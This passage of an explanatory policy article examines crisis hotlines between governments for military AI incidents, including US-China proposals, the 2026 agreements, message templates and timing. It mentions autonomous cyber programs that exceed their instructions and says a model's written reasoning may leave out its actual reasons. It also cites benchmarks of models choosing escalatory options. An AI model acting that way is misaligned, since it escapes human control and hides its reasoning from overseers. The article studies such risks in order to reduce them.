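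Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want armed forces to keep the models' written reasoning so that investigators can audit it. That is worth doing, but such reasoning can leave out the actual reasons for an output, so reading it should not count as the independent check.

A headquarters can test whether its reviewers are checking targets or just approving them. A low rejection rate is weak evidence either way, because reviewers who approve 990 of 1,000 targets may be careless or may be working with excellent software. Supervisors could add 50 deliberately faulty targets to the queue, with a safeguard that removes them before any order goes out, and count how many the reviewers reject. If reviewers rejected only five, the required check would be adding delay but very little protection.

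## When does calling the other side help?

A new photograph can show a reviewer what a building is, but not whether a foreign government ordered the cyberattack that just cut a military communications link. Often only people inside that government can find out whether the act was ordered or accidental, and even they may not know for the first few hours. "We cannot explain it yet" is still a useful answer because it gives the caller a reason to wait. It is also easier to believe than an instant denial, since few governments could establish within minutes why an autonomous program had acted.

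Contact can also correct a false belief about intentions. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that China feared a US attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that no attack was coming, and called again in January 2021. Li could not have learned this from satellite images. It is unknown whether the calls changed any Chinese decision.

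### Why a call may fail

A guilty government would usually deny an attack too, so a denial alone is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a cyberattack was deliberate. If the other side would send a denial 95 per cent of the time after an accident and 80 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, receiving one lowers the estimate only to 27 per cent. Seeing the attack stop could be much stronger evidence. If that would happen 90 per cent of the time after an accident but only 5 per cent of the time during a deliberate attack, the halt alone would lower the estimate from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. A caller should therefore offer something the recipient can check, such as a halt to the attack.

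True denials can fail for the same reason. In 1993 American officials did not accept China's denials about the Yinhe's cargo until inspectors searched the ship. False explanations make later ones harder to believe. In May 1960 the United States said that a U-2 spy plane lost over the Soviet Union had been studying the weather, and two days later Nikita Khrushchev announced that he had the pilot.

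The other side may not answer the call. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. According to Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University cited by The Straits Times, nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days or longer. If Freeman is right, an American officer should read little into an unanswered call, because Chinese officials might not answer whether Beijing was planning an attack or was as puzzled as Washington.

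Calls can also give away secrets. A government that reports a runaway cyber program admits that it was inside the other country's network and helps that country find the program. Asking about a hot plume reveals what a satellite can see. Asking Beijing about the Chinese ship's cargo might have revealed that American officials had intercepted messages about the manifest. Milley's critics in Congress objected to a different disclosure, accusing him of promising a rival advance warning of an attack.

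### The record of existing channels

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, a letter from Khrushchev had taken about half a day to reach Washington. The hotline carried text rather than speech, so translators had an exact wording to work from. On 8 June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty. Soviet commanders could have seen American carrier aircraft take off without knowing why. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate.

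A 1971 agreement also obliges the two countries to notify each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. After the NORAD false alarm of November 1979, contact came late and from the Soviet side, when Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter five days afterwards to complain about the danger.

Since 1988, Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow have handled routine messages, including at least 24 hours' notice of planned launches of long-range missiles. Russia said it would keep sending these notices when it suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023. In November 2024 it used the same channel before firing a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said the warning went out 30 minutes before launch. The warning helped American officers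 tell the launch from a surprise attack, but it could not prove that the missile, which can carry nuclear warheads, carried none. Such notice works only if it reaches the radar crew, which did not happen with the Norwegian rocket in 1995.

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors-general of military operations since 1971. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. India publicly admitted the accident two days later, after Pakistan protested. A 2005 agreement requires notice of missile tests, but it covers only planned launches of ballistic missiles. Pakistan's restraint, rather than any message, kept the incident from escalating.

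The same hotline worked much better on 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting. Pakistan's director-general called his Indian counterpart at 15:35 Indian time, and they agreed to stop all firing at 17:00. Other governments had been pressing both sides to stop, so the call alone did not end the fighting. Each country also accused the other of violations that night. But the two officers could give orders to their own forces, which embassy staff could not have done.

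The American and Chinese militaries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China has treated such contacts as something it can withdraw in protest, even during a confrontation, when both sides most need them. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a summary of a South China Morning Post report, Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two sides agreed to restore it, but they have used it little. A separate forum for naval and air safety, created in 1998, stopped at the same time as the hotline and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*.

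### Proposals for AI incidents

Since 2019, specialists from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Two participants published proposals in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only humans should be authorized to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or on its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell that this had happened.

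Sisson's rule would reduce the number of accidental attacks. But if both countries followed it, any cyberattack that still hit a nuclear command system would be more likely to be deliberate, and a government that blamed its software would be admitting that it had broken the rule. These drawbacks are probably worth accepting, since the attacks the rule would prevent are the hardest to explain in time. Neither side could easily verify that the other was complying.

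Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University also proposes banning AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. He suggests a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of automation. For example, one might require an officer to approve each cyberattack, while the other accepted a single approval at the start of a month-long campaign. An officer who called to say "a human was in control" would then mean something different depending on which country was calling.

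Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan make a similar proposal in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, written before the May 2026 summit in Beijing. They call for a standing channel through which leaders could find out whether an apparent signal reflects official policy, machine error or malicious manipulation. Their examples of what might go wrong are a model misjudging an adversary's intent, a decision-support tool recommending coercion with too much confidence, and a third party misusing an autonomous cyber tool.

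The channel suits the third example best, because both sides can see that something has happened. In the other two, the fault is inside one country's headquarters, and its officers would have to doubt their own software before they thought of calling. Jensen and Atalan's other recommendation would help more in those cases. They want each country to test any AI system used in nuclear, military or crisis decisions for escalation bias, invented facts and vulnerability to manipulation before deploying it. They single out Chinese models as escalatory, but the evidence for a national difference is weak. In one of their benchmarks, the Chinese model Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time, and two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so about as often, though all three models are now old.

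CSIS and Shen Yi of Fudan University, whom the Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted, both say that countries can cooperate without sharing their models or sensitive data. That is true of a hotline in general, but a report on a particular incident may still have to disclose what a system was doing and where.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals, but the summit in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced something close to Jiang's hotline. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two governments' trade negotiators had also discussed AI in the days before the summit. China's list of outcomes, in *China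 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026), includes a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contains the same commitments.

Xinhua lists a separate promise that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It is therefore unclear which line an officer should use if a military AI program caused an incident. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a civilian, has spoken about the AI channel more than any other American official. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

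The militaries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss further channels and ways to exchange information promptly. It was the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and neither side announced a finished memorandum. On 10 November Bessent said the governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported the speech and added that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

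Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it has the weakness Jiang warned about. "Major" and "involved" are vague, and Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

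On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, called for crisis hotlines between the West and China. The two governments had still not said whether their AI channel was working, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on the speech.

Staffing may matter more than equipment. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". At an earlier meeting in Geneva, in May 2024, the United States was represented by technical experts and China by political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. In an emergency, an engineer could not settle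 much with a diplomat who had no authority to discuss the technical evidence.

### A first message after an unexplained act

In the earlier example of automated cyber defences, country A's software disables a server that carries country B's military communications. Country A's duty officer learns of this several minutes later and has to send a first message. The wording below is invented.

| Part of the message | Example | Purpose |
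|---|---|---|
| What is known | "At 14:02 UTC one of our defensive programs disabled a server in your country." | Country B can compare the time and place with its own records |
| What is not known | "We do not know whether anyone authorised this or whether an outsider controlled the program." | Country A avoids a denial it may have to withdraw |
| What has been halted | "At 14:09 we cut the program's access to outside networks." | Country B can watch for further activity |
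| When the next report will come | "We will report again at 15:00, even if we have learned nothing more." | Silence before 15:00 does not look like evasion |
| How to check authenticity | "This is message 17. Confirm it through the second line." | Country B can detect a forgery |

The message to country B should not open with "this was an accident." If investigators later found that an officer had approved the action, country B would have good reason to distrust everything that followed. The message should also leave out anything country B does not need, such as how the program got into the server.

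To prevent forgery, the two countries can exchange public keys before any crisis. The sender's computer uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the text, and the recipient's computer checks it with the matching public key. The check fails if a single word has changed. Each message also carries a number and a time, so the recipient can reject a genuine message that an adversary has recorded and sent again. The recipient should then confirm the message through a separate line, using contact details already on file, because anyone who stole the secret key could sign a false message. Attacks on cryptography, which Metreweli listed among the risks MI6 is tracking, are another reason not to rely on signatures alone.

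In 2008, a man reportedly telephoned Pakistan's president while posing as India's foreign minister. Confirming the call through a known line would quickly have exposed him. Forgers can also invent conversations. *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026) reports that Metreweli cited a "completely fake" story about a call between the British and French leaders. If both governments kept the same numbered log of their calls, either could show a worried ally that no such call was in it.

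None of these checks establishes that a genuine message is true.

### Time to call and time to decide

With a prepared form, a duty officer might need five minutes to check the facts, three to complete the form and six to translate, send and authenticate it. If staff took one more minute to hand it to the person deciding, the whole process would take 15 minutes. This assumes the officer may send the message without asking the country's leaders, whose approval could take a day or more. The table uses these illustrative times.

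| Situation | Time before the decision or event | Prepared message (15 minutes) | Message that leaders must approve (a day or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile alert, 30-minute flight | About 17 minutes | Barely in time | Too late |
| Missile alert, 15-minute flight | Less than 15 minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Automated reply to a cyberattack | Seconds | Too late | Too late |
| Human decision to retaliate for a cyberattack | Hours or days | In time | Perhaps in time |
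| Two warships about to collide | About three minutes | Too late | Too late |
| Governments' response to a collision | Hours or days | In time | Perhaps in time |

The missile case is worse than the table suggests. The other side would have to begin writing its message at the moment of an accidental launch for it to arrive two minutes before the president was due to choose. If American officers sent a question at minute four, and the question and the reply each took 15 minutes, the answer would arrive at minute 34, after the first warheads had arrived. Notice sent before a planned launch is therefore far more useful in nuclear warning than a hotline used after an alert. If a launch is accidental, a president who can safely wait has more time to hear an explanation.

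An AI-incident hotline would probably help most after a cyberattack. A call could reach commanders before they dispersed aircraft or ordered retaliation, though it could not stop one program from responding to another. If the caller admits uncertainty and reports a halt early, that message could be the best evidence commanders have when they must decide.

Two ships two nautical miles apart and closing at a combined 40 knots would meet in three minutes, so their officers need to speak directly by radio. Their governments can deal with the aftermath. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review how well their forces had followed the agreed rules for such encounters. These arrangements work less well if one vessel has no crew, because someone ashore would have to be listening on its radio and have the authority to turn the vessel away.
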